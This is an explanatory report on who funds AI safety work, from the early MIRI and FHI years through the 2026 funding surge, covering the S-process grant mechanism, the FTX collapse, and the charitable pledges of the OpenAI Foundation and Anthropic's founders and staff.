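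Berger argues that many rich people give little because they doubt they can find good projects. Coefficient Giving now offers them pooled funds, lists of grants that suit their interests, and free advice, mainly for those who want to give more than $250,000 a year. Donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna gave over $100 million through it in 2024 and over $200 million in 2025. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that most of the outside money given before the name change went to global health. The couple's fortune therefore still pays for most of the AI work.

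That could change if employees of AI companies become major donors. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) cites an estimate that planned share sales by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in new charitable assets. Smith describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic's executives, but Berger told him that it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation."

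New donors on that scale would make the shortage of grantmakers much worse. At the end of October, Coefficient Giving put a new managing director in charge of its work with major donors, though Berger had told Smith that he had "basically no idea" how much money to expect.

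## What did Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and the FTX Future Fund add?

Coefficient Giving was one of several large funders after 2015. Jaan Tallinn has been giving for longer, and the fund he finances has organised about $216 million in grants since 2019. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of tokens that had been sent to him unsolicited. The FTX Future Fund opened in 2022 and might have outspent Tallinn, but it lasted only nine months.

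### Tallinn's money

Tallinn was one of the engineers who built Skype and became rich when eBay bought the company in 2005. He later invested in AI companies, including DeepMind, and led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's fortunes both depend heavily on AI. If so, a crash in the value of AI companies would shrink their donations. A commenter on Chen's questions thought this might not matter much, because grants would be less valuable if AI had stalled.

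After his early gifts to MIRI and the Cambridge centre, Tallinn wanted a more systematic way to choose recipients. The Survival and Flourishing Fund started in 2019 with about $2 million of his money, given through another charity. It describes itself as a "virtual fund", because it collects and evaluates applications while the donors make the gifts.

Its annual total has since grown about thirtyfold. The table gives amounts in millions of dollars. The figures for rounds come mostly from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, and the yearly totals come from the fund's chart. Longterm Wiki has an older copy of the chart that covers the years to 2025.

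| Year | Announced rounds | Fund's yearly total |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 2020 | 5.4 | 5 |
| 2021 | 19.4 | 20 |
| 2022 | 18.1 | 16 |
| 2023 | 42.3 | 33 |
| 2024 | 24.0 | 41 |
| 2025 | 34.9 | 35 |
| 2026 | 63.6 | 64 |

The 2023 rounds include $9.6 million that Tallinn gave through a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants, which the chart apparently leaves out. For 2024, the chart shows $17 million more than the rounds. That year the fund set up a committee that makes grants without waiting for applications, which may explain much of the difference.

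Some of the money came from other donors. The round in late 2021 had three funders, and the Future of Life Institute joined Tallinn in funding one in 2023. The money also supported work outside AI. In 2025 AI projects received about $29 million of the $34.3 million recommended, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), and the rest went to biosecurity and other subjects, including fertility and forecasting.

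Manifund reports that Tallinn's priorities now include off-switches, speed limits on AI, liability laws and certificates for data centres. He has also promised at least $5 million towards a prize for starting inspections between leading AI companies. The inspectors would look for dangers such as a model escaping its test environment before release.

### How the S-process works

Evaluators in the S-process estimate how much good each additional dollar given to an applicant would do, rather than voting on applications. A computer program then calculates the grants from these estimates. The S stands for "simulation". Tallinn developed the method with the mathematician Andrew Critch, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, and two others, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations*.

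The funders first agree on between four and twelve evaluators, who read the applications and question the applicants. Each evaluator then draws a curve for every applicant they have studied, showing the value of each additional dollar, from the first dollar to the point where more money would be useless. For example, a small team may badly need $200,000 to keep its staff but have no use for $2 million. The evaluators read one another's notes, argue about them, and revise their curves.

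The funders also draw curves, but for the evaluators. A funder who trusts one evaluator most will put a high value on the first dollars that evaluator directs, and a lower value on later dollars, after the evaluator's best ideas have been funded.

The program then hands out the budget in small steps, perhaps $1,000 at a time. At each step, it finds the evaluator with the highest value on the funder's curves and gives the money to the applicant that this evaluator values most. Both values then fall, and the program repeats this until the money runs out or nobody has a use for more.

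Suppose a funder has $600,000 and the program works in steps of $100,000. Two evaluators, Ruth and Omar, have studied the three applicants, which are a laboratory that tests AI models, a policy group and a mathematics institute. The first six rows below show how much each evaluator values each successive $100,000 that an applicant receives, regardless of which evaluator directs it. The last two rows show how much the funder values each $100,000 that Ruth or Omar directs.

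| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth: laboratory | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Ruth: policy group | 7 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Ruth: mathematics institute | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Omar: laboratory | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Omar: policy group | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Omar: mathematics institute | 9 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Funder: Ruth | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Funder: Omar | 9 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The program makes six choices. The numbers in brackets are the winning value and the next highest.

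| Step | Evaluator | Applicant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ruth (10, 9) | Laboratory (10, 7) |
| 2 | Omar (9, 8) | Mathematics institute (9, 5) |
| 3 | Ruth (8, 5) | Laboratory (8, 7) |
| 4 | Ruth (6, 5) | Policy group (7, 6) |
| 5 | Omar (5, 4) | Mathematics institute (6, 4) |
| 6 | Ruth (4, 1) | Laboratory (6, 4) |

The laboratory gets $300,000, the mathematics institute $200,000 and the policy group $100,000. Ruth thinks a grant to the mathematics institute would be worthless, but the institute still gets twice as much as the policy group, which both evaluators like. If the program averaged their values instead, the policy group would get $200,000 and the institute $100,000.

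The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2-process recommendations announcement* (2021) explains that the method deliberately favours projects that excite at least one evaluator over projects that everyone finds acceptable. This suits a field in which experts disagree about what will work, though it also lets one enthusiastic but badly mistaken evaluator direct a lot of money. The fund now gives some weight to agreement by adding an imaginary evaluator whose curves average everyone else's. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) attributes $3.58 million of that year's recommendations to this "Synthetic Mean Recommender".

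Evaluators may also be tempted to understate how much they like a popular project, hoping someone else will pay for it. If Omar had loved the laboratory, he could have left Ruth to fund it and saved his share for mathematics. The discussions make such understatement harder to hide but do not remove the temptation. The funders have the final say and can change any amount.

Since 2025, applicants have also been able to take some of their money as a matching pledge, which they receive only if other donors give too. Matching pledges made up about $9.7 million of the 2025 recommendations. The fund hopes they will make its recipients less dependent on it.

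### The 2026 round

In 2026 the fund recommended $63.13 million for 115 grants in its main round, more than twice the top of its $14–28 million estimate. Tallinn is contributing $34.10 million of that, and Moskovitz, who joined as a second funder, is contributing $29.03 million.

Moskovitz and Tallinn often support the same groups, but in very different amounts. Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, is due to receive $3.0 million from Moskovitz and $671,000 from Tallinn. Together they are giving about $1.5 million to PauseAI Global, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI. Of the two, only Tallinn is supporting METR, which measures what AI systems can do, with $2.2 million, mostly as a matching pledge.

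The fund divides its evaluators into the Main, Fairness and Freedom tracks. It expected the Freedom Track to recommend $2–4 million, but the track recommended $31.22 million, almost half the total. The same estimate had been far too low in 2025, when the track recommended $13.99 million. Evaluators could consider applications outside their own subject, so the track names are a poor guide to where the money went.

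In September Ethan Ashkie, chief executive of Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that runs the process, wrote that the round's process had "created confusion and uncertainty", provoked a backlash from some evaluators and delayed decisions. The company also refused to process some grants that evaluators had recommended. It does not want to support people who advocate violence, or work likely to inflame public debate about AI.

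To help it judge disputed grants, the company asked nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 proposals. It first told evaluators that this panel could approve or veto grants, although the panel was only advisory. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) attributes the mistake to confusion inside the company.

Only four of the nine organisations have agreed to be named. Three of them, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation, are due to receive between about $490,000 and $1.04 million each from the same round. Organisations that know the field well enough to advise will often be applicants too, so it is more important to know who the other five are.

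One of the evaluators criticised the whole system in *SFF is very suboptimal*. The fund had said the work would take 30 hours, but it took much longer. The software was full of bugs, the applications were so long that the critic probably read none in full, and applicants waited five months for a decision. A member of the fund's team replied that evaluators had to form opinions on only 50 of about 200 proposals, and that faster grants had already provided more than $8 million in April and May.

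The critic also found that some evaluators had drawn curves that did not match their opinions, which is a more basic problem for the S-process. One evaluator's curves implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, and the evaluator changed some of them after the critic objected. The program cannot detect such mistakes, and most are probably less obvious. Still, the critic guessed that the fund's grants did more than half as much good as a better system could have done with the same budget.

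### Buterin's unexpected fortune

The anonymous creators of Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency that began as a joke, sent Buterin about half of all the tokens without asking him. They expected him to leave the tokens untouched, which would have kept them off the market. The price then soared. In May 2021 Buterin gave large amounts of them to an Indian COVID relief fund and the Future of Life Institute, and destroyed most of the rest.

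The institute valued the gift it received at about $665 million, roughly 100 times the grants it had awarded in 2015 with money from Musk and Coefficient Giving. The cash it received may have been quite different, because selling trillions of tokens pushes down their price. The exact amount raised by the sales is unclear.

The institute used the gift mainly as an endowment, so it no longer needed regular donations. It also announced a $25 million grants programme on existential risk and set up fellowships in Buterin's name for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers.

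In 2025 it made eight grants worth a total of $7.08 million, about 1% of the value it had put on the tokens Buterin gave. The largest were $2.3 million for the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment and $1.95 million for the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Another $1 million went to HITRECORD, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt's media company.

The Future of Life Institute has stopped taking applications for the doctoral fellowship while it reassesses the programme. The only programme still open pays people who make media about AI safety. The institute also has its own policy and communications staff, so its grants are only part of its spending. But its recent projects, which it lists under slogans such as "Fighting for a human future", are very different from the academic competition it ran in 2015.

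Buterin later set out his own approach to AI in a 2023 essay. He took the risk of extinction seriously but wanted people to develop defensive technologies faster, such as better cybersecurity and protection against pandemics. He was wary of solutions that would give a few governments or companies control over everyone else. He may therefore disagree with campaigners who want governments to impose strict limits on AI.

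MIRI also received cryptocurrency donations in 2021, about $4 million from Buterin and $15.6 million from an anonymous donor. The anonymous gift was about 16 times what MIRI spent in 2014.

### The FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried, the main founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was an effective altruist who said he had gone into finance to make money to give away. His foundation opened the Future Fund in February 2022 to pay for work on the long-run future. The philosopher Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Coefficient Giving, led it, and the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill advised it. They planned to spend at least $100 million that year and perhaps up to $1 billion. For comparison, Coefficient Giving spent about $73 million on AI safety in 2022.

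The fund's staff could not find enough good projects alone, so they gave more than 100 people, called regrantors, their own budgets or the right to recommend grants. By the end of June the fund had committed about $130 million to more than 250 grants and investments. Regrantors chose most of these, but the ones the staff chose were much larger and made up more than half the money. The fund also held an open call and accepted about 4% of applications.

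AI safety projects were awarded an estimated $32 million between February and August, though some of that may never have been paid. The awards included $5 million for Ought, a non-profit, to build an AI research assistant, and $1.5 million for Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, to work on alignment theory.

In early November a news report raised doubts about the finances of Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, but FTX could not repay them because it had lent billions of dollars of their money to Alameda. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November and warned that the fund probably could not honour many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A court later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for fraud.

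Some people had left jobs or hired staff because they expected grants that never arrived. In September the fund had offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that changed its views on the risks of AI, but the fund collapsed before the competition closed. Coefficient Giving ran a smaller contest in 2023, with $225,000 in prizes. It also invited applications from people who had lost FTX funding.

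Grantees who had already been paid risked having to return the money, because FTX's new managers were trying to recover funds for its customers and other creditors. American bankruptcy law lets them reclaim some payments made in the 90 days before a company files, and sometimes gifts made up to two years before, or even earlier. A small charity could therefore owe money it had already spent on salaries.

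Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to pay back $26.8 million, the full amount it had received from FTX in 2022. Christiano's Alignment Research Center decided to return its $1.25 million because it thought the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors.

FTX's collapse did not discredit regranting, since the regrantors had no part in the fraud at the exchange. Manifund started a similar programme in 2023, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund has increased its own regrantors' combined budget from $4 million to about $20 million.

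### The Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund made smaller grants than any of these donors did. The Centre for Effective Altruism started it in 2017, and through 2024 it gave about $5–6 million a year in 100 to 200 grants. A typical grant paid for someone to learn machine learning, try independent research or change careers. Its median grant was about $23,000, compared with $265,000 for Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants.

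Small grants let people without a university job or a well-known employer show what they could do. But they take a lot of work per dollar, because someone has to read an application for $20,000 with almost as much care as one for $200,000. The fund's managers worked part-time, and its public records list only 20 grants in 2025, worth $1.2 million.

The fund closed in August 2026. Its outgoing managers partly blamed difficulties within their parent organisation over grants to individuals, companies and projects close to politics. It had about $3.7 million left. Roughly $2.8 million was for existing applicants, mostly through the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new platform that Habryka built on the ideas behind the S-process. The other $0.9 million went to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which has a full-time head but had not published any grants by 1 November.

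Several of the old managers plan to keep making grants elsewhere. People who want a small grant to start working in the field can also apply to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that took over Coefficient Giving's career grants in September. By November it had made 1,276 grants, averaging about $7,000.

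## Who pays in 2026, and how much?

Private donors expect to give roughly $1.85 billion to AI safety in 2026, more than three times as much as in 2025. Coefficient Giving accounts for over half of that. The founders and staff of AI companies may soon have far more to give than all current donors combined, but the majority of them can't sell or donate most of their shares until 2027.

### The funders and their totals

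The table gives figures in millions of dollars from Manifund's bulletin of 1 November 2026. The last column shows where each 2026 figure comes from, including what the funders have published.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026, expected | Basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Its own forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Manifund's estimate; over 130 in preparation in June |
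| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Target on a hiring page that Longview has since removed |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Upper limit for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | 100 | Plan in a job advertisement; over 60 raised by August |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Recommended grants, all causes |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Its forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | Private communication to Manifund |
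| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Grants to 1 November, projected to December |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | No figure | 10 | One year's share of a €50 million commitment |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Donations to 1 November, projected to December |
| Long-Term Future Fund and its successor | 1.2 | 4 | Money left when the old fund closed |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 | |

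Coefficient Giving's share of the funding falls from 72% in 2025 to 54% in 2026. The 72% is based on Manifund's figure of $409 million, the total for two of Coefficient Giving's funds, one of which covers catastrophic risks more broadly. If we use the $351 million that Coefficient Giving itself reported, its share in 2025 was 69%.

Several of the other funders are new or little known. Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit formerly called Polaris Ventures, supports work on the misuse of AI, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them. The Astralis Foundation pools money from more than a dozen donors and focuses on Europe and Asia, including China. JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at the investment company BlackRock, runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund almost alone and looks for funding gaps that need filling quickly. The former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and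 his wife Wendy finance Schmidt Sciences, which mostly supports academics. The GTR AI Safety Fund belongs to a Berlin foundation that the technology investor Jan Beckers set up with his sister Lisa.

### Why $1.85 billion is not a true total

The biggest problem with the 2026 column is that it counts hoped-for giving alongside grants. The OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis account for $650 million of it, more than a third, and none has published grants anywhere near that amount. If the OpenAI Foundation gave only the $130 million it was preparing in June, Astralis gave the $60 million it had raised by August, and the other two repeated their 2025 giving, the total would be about $1.5 billion, and Coefficient Giving's share would be two-thirds.

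Coefficient Giving's $1 billion is also hard to check. Its public lists showed about $287 million in grants for 2026 by mid-October. The three large grants missing from those lists, to Resolution, Redwood Research and Jacob Tsimerman's institute, add at least $240 million. The rest may be other unpublished grants or grants its staff still expected to make.

Forecasts can also be too low. Lightcone Commons originally expected its first round to distribute $15–25 million, and now expects about $45 million.

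Double counting is a smaller problem. In 2025, Coefficient Giving awarded $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot, which now makes its own grants. The Tactical Opportunities Fund sends some of its money through Manifund. Moskovitz is paying for parts of the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons rounds, and some of that money may also appear in Coefficient Giving's forecast. But removing all of Moskovitz's contributions to the two rounds and everything from BlueDot and Manifund would lower the total by only about $53 million, or 3%.

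The overlap can cause more trouble for anyone adding up what recipients report. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), an announcement by a Berkeley research group, lists five main supporters, including Coefficient Giving and the Georgetown think tank whose launch it funded. Some of the money may therefore have passed through two organisations before reaching the group.

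The table also leaves out some donors. The Future of Life Institute made $7 million in grants in 2025. Halcyon Futures, which helps people start new safety organisations, offers seed grants of up to $3 million but publishes no yearly total. Manifund excluded the Navigation Fund, the foundation of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, because it seems never to have given the $20 million a year it once announced for AI safety.

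The 2025 column is probably somewhat low too. Astralis raised and gave out more than $30 million in its first 18 months, some of it probably in 2025, but Manifund has no figure for Astralis that year.

### How large is it?

The total expected for 2026 is roughly a thousand times the amount that MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute spent in 2014, which was about $1.75 million. Even the cautious total of $1.5 billion is more than 800 times that amount. The comparison is rough because the 2026 money is mostly promised rather than spent.

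The field is still small compared with the AI industry. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, about 44 times what donors expect to give to AI safety all year. Its revenue in the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026). Neither number measures spending on building models, since Anthropic also has to pay to run them for its customers. The donors' total excludes what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

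### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million. By the end of the year, after OpenAI's restructuring, it had $167 billion in assets. That was more than any other American charity had, including Harvard University and the Gates Foundation, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes The New York Times. About $140.2 billion of this was equity in OpenAI, a stake of roughly 26%, and the other $26.8 billion was rights to more shares.

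The OpenAI Foundation has sped up its giving in 2026. It approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and has paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Times. The foundation had promised to grant $1 billion within a year, and it met that promise because it counted approved agreements rather than payments.

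However, $1 billion is only 0.6% of the OpenAI Foundation's assets. Private foundations such as Musk's must pay out about 5% a year. The OpenAI Foundation is not a private foundation, but if the rule applied to it, it would have to give away more than $8 billion a year.

It is hard to tell how much of the $1 billion is for AI safety. The foundation has three main programmes, on life sciences, "AI resilience" and civil society. AI resilience covers the safety of AI models, but also defences against pandemics and cyberattacks and the effects of AI on young people. In June the foundation was preparing more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience. It had not published a list of them by 1 November, so outsiders can't tell how much of that money is for research on AI models.

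The OpenAI Foundation has been more open about its other grants. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announces more than $125 million to create and preserve scientific data for medical research. *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) lists 163 American non-profits that will share $50 million for community services, the arts and local journalism. The foundation has also joined the Rockefeller Foundation in a $50 million partnership to help cities improve public services with AI.

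The resilience team has little capacity to do more. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba leads it, and the foundation has publicly named only two other members. If the three distribute the $250 million that Manifund expects, each will be responsible for more than $80 million. The foundation is looking for a programme officer for AI model safety, but researchers have no way to apply for money.

### Anthropic's founders and staff

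Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 after selling 980 million shares at $83 each, a price that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Three groups of the company's shares are supposed to go to good causes. The values below use the 23 November closing price of $87.64 and the figures in Canelakes's *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026).

| Source | Approximate value | Commitment | Timing |
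|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | Anthropic has transferred the shares to a company it owns | No timetable |
| Staff donations and Anthropic's matching gifts | $70 billion | Staff pledge shares, which Anthropic matches | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Seven founders | $118 billion | Not legally binding | Some from spring 2027, the rest by November 2027 |

The fund already holds its shares, but it may do little for independent safety research. Anthropic explained in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that it keeps its safety research inside the business because that work also has commercial value. It suggested that the fund might make large donations to traditional charities or pay particular groups of people directly, and gave job disruption as an example of a problem the fund could address. Anthropic owns the fund outright and can decide how to use it,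 but has ruled out spending the shares on lobbying or political campaigns.

Staff donations are more promising for the field. About half of Anthropic's employees take part in its donation programme. For each share an employee pledges, the company adds three if the employee is longer-serving and one if they are newer. If a tenth of the staff's shares and the matching gifts went to AI safety, the field would receive $7 billion, almost four times what all the funders in the first table together expect to give in 2026.

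But nobody knows which causes the staff will choose. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) reports that charities working on global health and animal welfare also hope for their donations. Employees can also put shares into donor-advised funds and wait years before recommending a charity.

Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares. In October, before the listing, this promise was worth nearly $80 billion, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). At the listing price it was worth $112 billion. In its filing for investors, Anthropic called the promises "voluntary, revocable expressions" of what the founders intend. The founders have not settled the amounts, dates or recipients, so aid agencies would call these promises pledges rather than commitments.

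The listing released only a little of this wealth. On the first day, staff could sell 10% of their shares. Most holders must wait up to 180 days to sell the rest, although the wait could end earlier, after Anthropic reports its results for the first quarter of 2027. The founders must wait up to a year, but can sell some of their shares after about six months. The listing's main immediate effect was to give the shares a public price, which makes it easier for charities to plan but also to become overoptimistic.

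Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May that the wealth created by leading AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to American giving. The estimate covers intended giving to all causes. AsiaOne also quotes the historian Benjamin Soskis, who thinks AI donors may feel more urgency than earlier generations did but has found few technology executives who "actually managed to empty the safe".

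Anthropic's recent donations also cover a broad range of causes. It has promised $200 million to study and respond to AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places young workers in non-profits, and $50 million for charities around San Francisco. It also gave $40 million to a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, whose work is closer to AI safety but is not research.

### What would happen if AI shares fell?

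AI shares fell in the autumn of 2026. American share indexes reached seven-month lows on the day Anthropic listed (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Chip companies lost about a quarter of their value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., 2026, *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*), and technology shares dropped again on 4 December. Anthropic's shares lost 10% in the two trading days after their first close.

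The amount set aside for charity rises and falls with these share prices. The Public Benefit Fund, the staff pledges and the matching gifts were together worth about $156 billion at $95 a share and $144 billion at $87.64. A further 25% fall in the price would reduce that to about $108 billion.

Grants for 2026 are less exposed to a fall in AI shares, though even a rough estimate of the effect depends on many assumptions. Coefficient Giving, the OpenAI Foundation, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons account for $1.36 billion of the expected total, or 73%, and much of their money comes from fortunes that probably depend on AI. If all four cut their giving by the same percentage as AI shares fell, a fall of a quarter would reduce the total by about $340 million, to $1.5 billion. A fall of three-quarters would reduce it to about $830 million, still more than in 2025.

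The actual cuts could be smaller, because a foundation can spend a larger share of what it has left. The OpenAI Foundation could lose most of its wealth and still afford its present grants many times over, if it could turn shares into cash. The cuts could also be larger if frightened donors stopped giving until prices recovered. It is unclear how much of Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune depends on AI. In 2025 they moved their Anthropic shares to a non-profit they haven't named, to avoid profiting personally.

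Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on the value of those same companies. This describes the donations people expect from 2027 well. It is less true of the grants in the table, most of which donors could probably have afforded without either company going public. The greater danger is that organisations will hire people and sign leases expecting new money that never arrives, as some did with FTX.

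A funder that refuses money from AI companies can still face this risk. Astralis takes no money from the major companies or their employees, which helps protect its independence, but its donors may still own technology shares.

### Money from governments and companies

Public agencies now pay for some of the research they ignored before 2015. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, runs the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million. Some of the money comes from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Schmidt Sciences and the Tactical Opportunities Fund, but Manifund found no published breakdown of the contributions.

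In the United States, the military research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) run AI Forge, with help from the government's centre for testing AI. It pays for university research on how to understand, control and check AI systems. Its second call for proposals offers one-year awards of about $1.5 million. A single award is nearly as large as the whole field's estimated budget in 2014, and more than ten times the typical project grant in Musk's competition, which covered up to three years. The NSF's involvement is a considerable change from 2015, when the Future of Life Institute looked for ideas that the NSF would probably reject.

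AI companies have given less cash to outsiders. Their shared AI Safety Fund has little more than $10 million, some of it from Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and two other foundations. It has made two rounds of grants. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* says the remaining money will go to narrow projects on urgent problems. Manifund found no new grants in 2026 and thinks the fund may be closing.

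Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, made a much larger promise in October 2026, to provide computing power that it values at $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. That is about $50 million a year, more than most of the private funders in the first table expect to give. Researchers can use computing power to train and test large models, but it can't pay their salaries, and it probably costs Nvidia less than the stated value.

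Some programmes combine corporate, philanthropic and government money. In 2026 Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, the British research agency ARIA and others offered up to $10 million for studies of what happens when many AI systems interact. It would be difficult to add such programmes to the private total without counting some money twice, because the same funders appear in both.

### What large foundations fund instead

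Most of the donors in the first table made their money in technology or finance. Older American foundations have also become interested in AI, but mainly in questions other than safety. Ten of them, including the Ford, MacArthur and Mellon foundations, started Humanity AI, which plans to spend $500 million over five years, or about $100 million a year. That is about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026.

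Its main subjects are education; work and the economy; and the humanities, arts and culture. In September 2026 Humanity AI (2026) invited American non-profits to apply for $10 million in grants for projects led by local communities. For example, teachers might help decide how their schools use AI, or artists might seek protection for their work. Humanity AI particularly encouraged applications from people who had never thought they had a role in shaping AI. A project on whether a powerful model might deceive its developers would not fit any of the three subjects.

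These choices make sense because Ford, Mellon and the others already supported workers, schools and the arts, and know people in those fields who can judge an application. To fund alignment research, they would have to build that knowledge from scratch. They may also think that harm to workers and students is more certain than a future catastrophe, and that Coefficient Giving already funds enough work on preventing one.

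The Packard Foundation is on both sides of the division. It helped found Humanity AI, but it also contributed to the AI companies' safety fund and gave $150,000 to the SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute.

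## Why did the first researchers come from philosophy?

Mathematicians and computer scientists had written about the risks of AI since the 1950s, but philosophers were the first to make those risks a subject of academic research. MIRI, the first organisation to work on the problem full time, mostly employed people with backgrounds outside philosophy.

Roytburg and Miller give the usual account, in which AI safety "originates with philosophers like Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky". Bostrom has a doctorate in philosophy and ran an institute in Oxford's philosophy faculty. Yudkowsky never went to university. MIRI's *Our Team* calls him a decision theorist, someone who studies how an agent should choose between actions. That is a philosophical subject, but mathematicians and economists work on it too.

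### What the early staff had studied

The table lists some of the people who did research at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) between 2005 and 2014. Most entries come from biographies published by MIRI, FHI, CFAR (a rationality-training organisation that Anna Salamon helped found) and World Transformed.

| Researcher | Institute | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | MIRI | Self-taught |
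| Anna Salamon | MIRI | Mathematics degree; left graduate school in philosophy in 2008 to work on AI risk |
| Carl Shulman | MIRI | Philosophy degree, then law school and a hedge fund |
| Benya Fallenstein | MIRI | Mathematics degree |
| Nate Soares | MIRI | Software engineer at Google |
| Nick Bostrom | FHI | Philosophy |
| Anders Sandberg | FHI | Computational neuroscience |
| Rebecca Roache | FHI | Philosophy |
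| Nicholas Shackel | FHI | Philosophy |
| Eric Mandelbaum | FHI | Philosophy and cognitive science |
| Rafaela Hillerbrand | FHI | Doctorates in philosophy and physics |
| Stuart Armstrong | FHI | Doctorate in mathematics |

FHI had more philosophers, but most of them were not studying AI. Sandberg (2024) recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that the institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom in its early years. Its first major project was a European study of the ethics of human enhancement, such as using drugs to improve memory. Roache and Shackel worked on enhancement, Hillerbrand on catastrophic risks, and Mandelbaum on belief and moral psychology. None of their four profiles mentions AI.

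AI became a main subject at FHI only around 2010. Bostrom had begun a book on existential risk in 2009, and the chapter on AI kept growing until it became *Superintelligence*. FHI's first technical AI safety researchers, hired in 2011 and 2012, were Armstrong, a mathematician, and Daniel Dewey, who had already done research for MIRI.

MIRI's early researchers produced little that a university would have recognised as research. MIRI's *September 2012 Newsletter* (2012) thanks eight of them and reports that they had more peer-reviewed publications due that year than MIRI had published in its whole history. Until then they had mostly written essays and reports, many about what a machine should value and how it should reason. People who call the early field philosophical usually mean this writing, whatever degrees the writers had.

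### Mathematicians gave the first warnings

In 1951 Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, said in a lecture that people should expect machines to take control eventually. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener described something close to the alignment problem. He warned that people might be unable to interfere with a fast machine once it had started, so they had better be sure the purpose they gave it was the one they really wanted.

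I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, introduced the idea of an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. In 1970 he hoped, according to pedrochaves in *History of AI Risk Thought*, that people would discuss the dangers thoroughly within a decade, but they did not. In 1984 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, worried that machines might not do what people want because people find it hard to express.

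None of these men built a research programme around the danger. Philosophers came first only in that Bostrom gave the subject a permanent home at a university, where people could publish papers about it and train others. Yudkowsky had started an organisation outside the universities five years earlier.

### There was nothing to test

No superintelligent machine existed in 2005, so researchers had to reason from assumptions about what one might be like, and philosophers are used to arguing about imaginary cases.

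Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist who won one of Musk's grants, saw his colleagues react badly to this. In Prospect's *Artificial intelligence* (2016), he describes a talk Bostrom gave that year at a leading AI conference. Oren Etzioni drew supportive laughter from the audience when he pointed out that the talk contained no data, though he accepted that the problem made this unavoidable.

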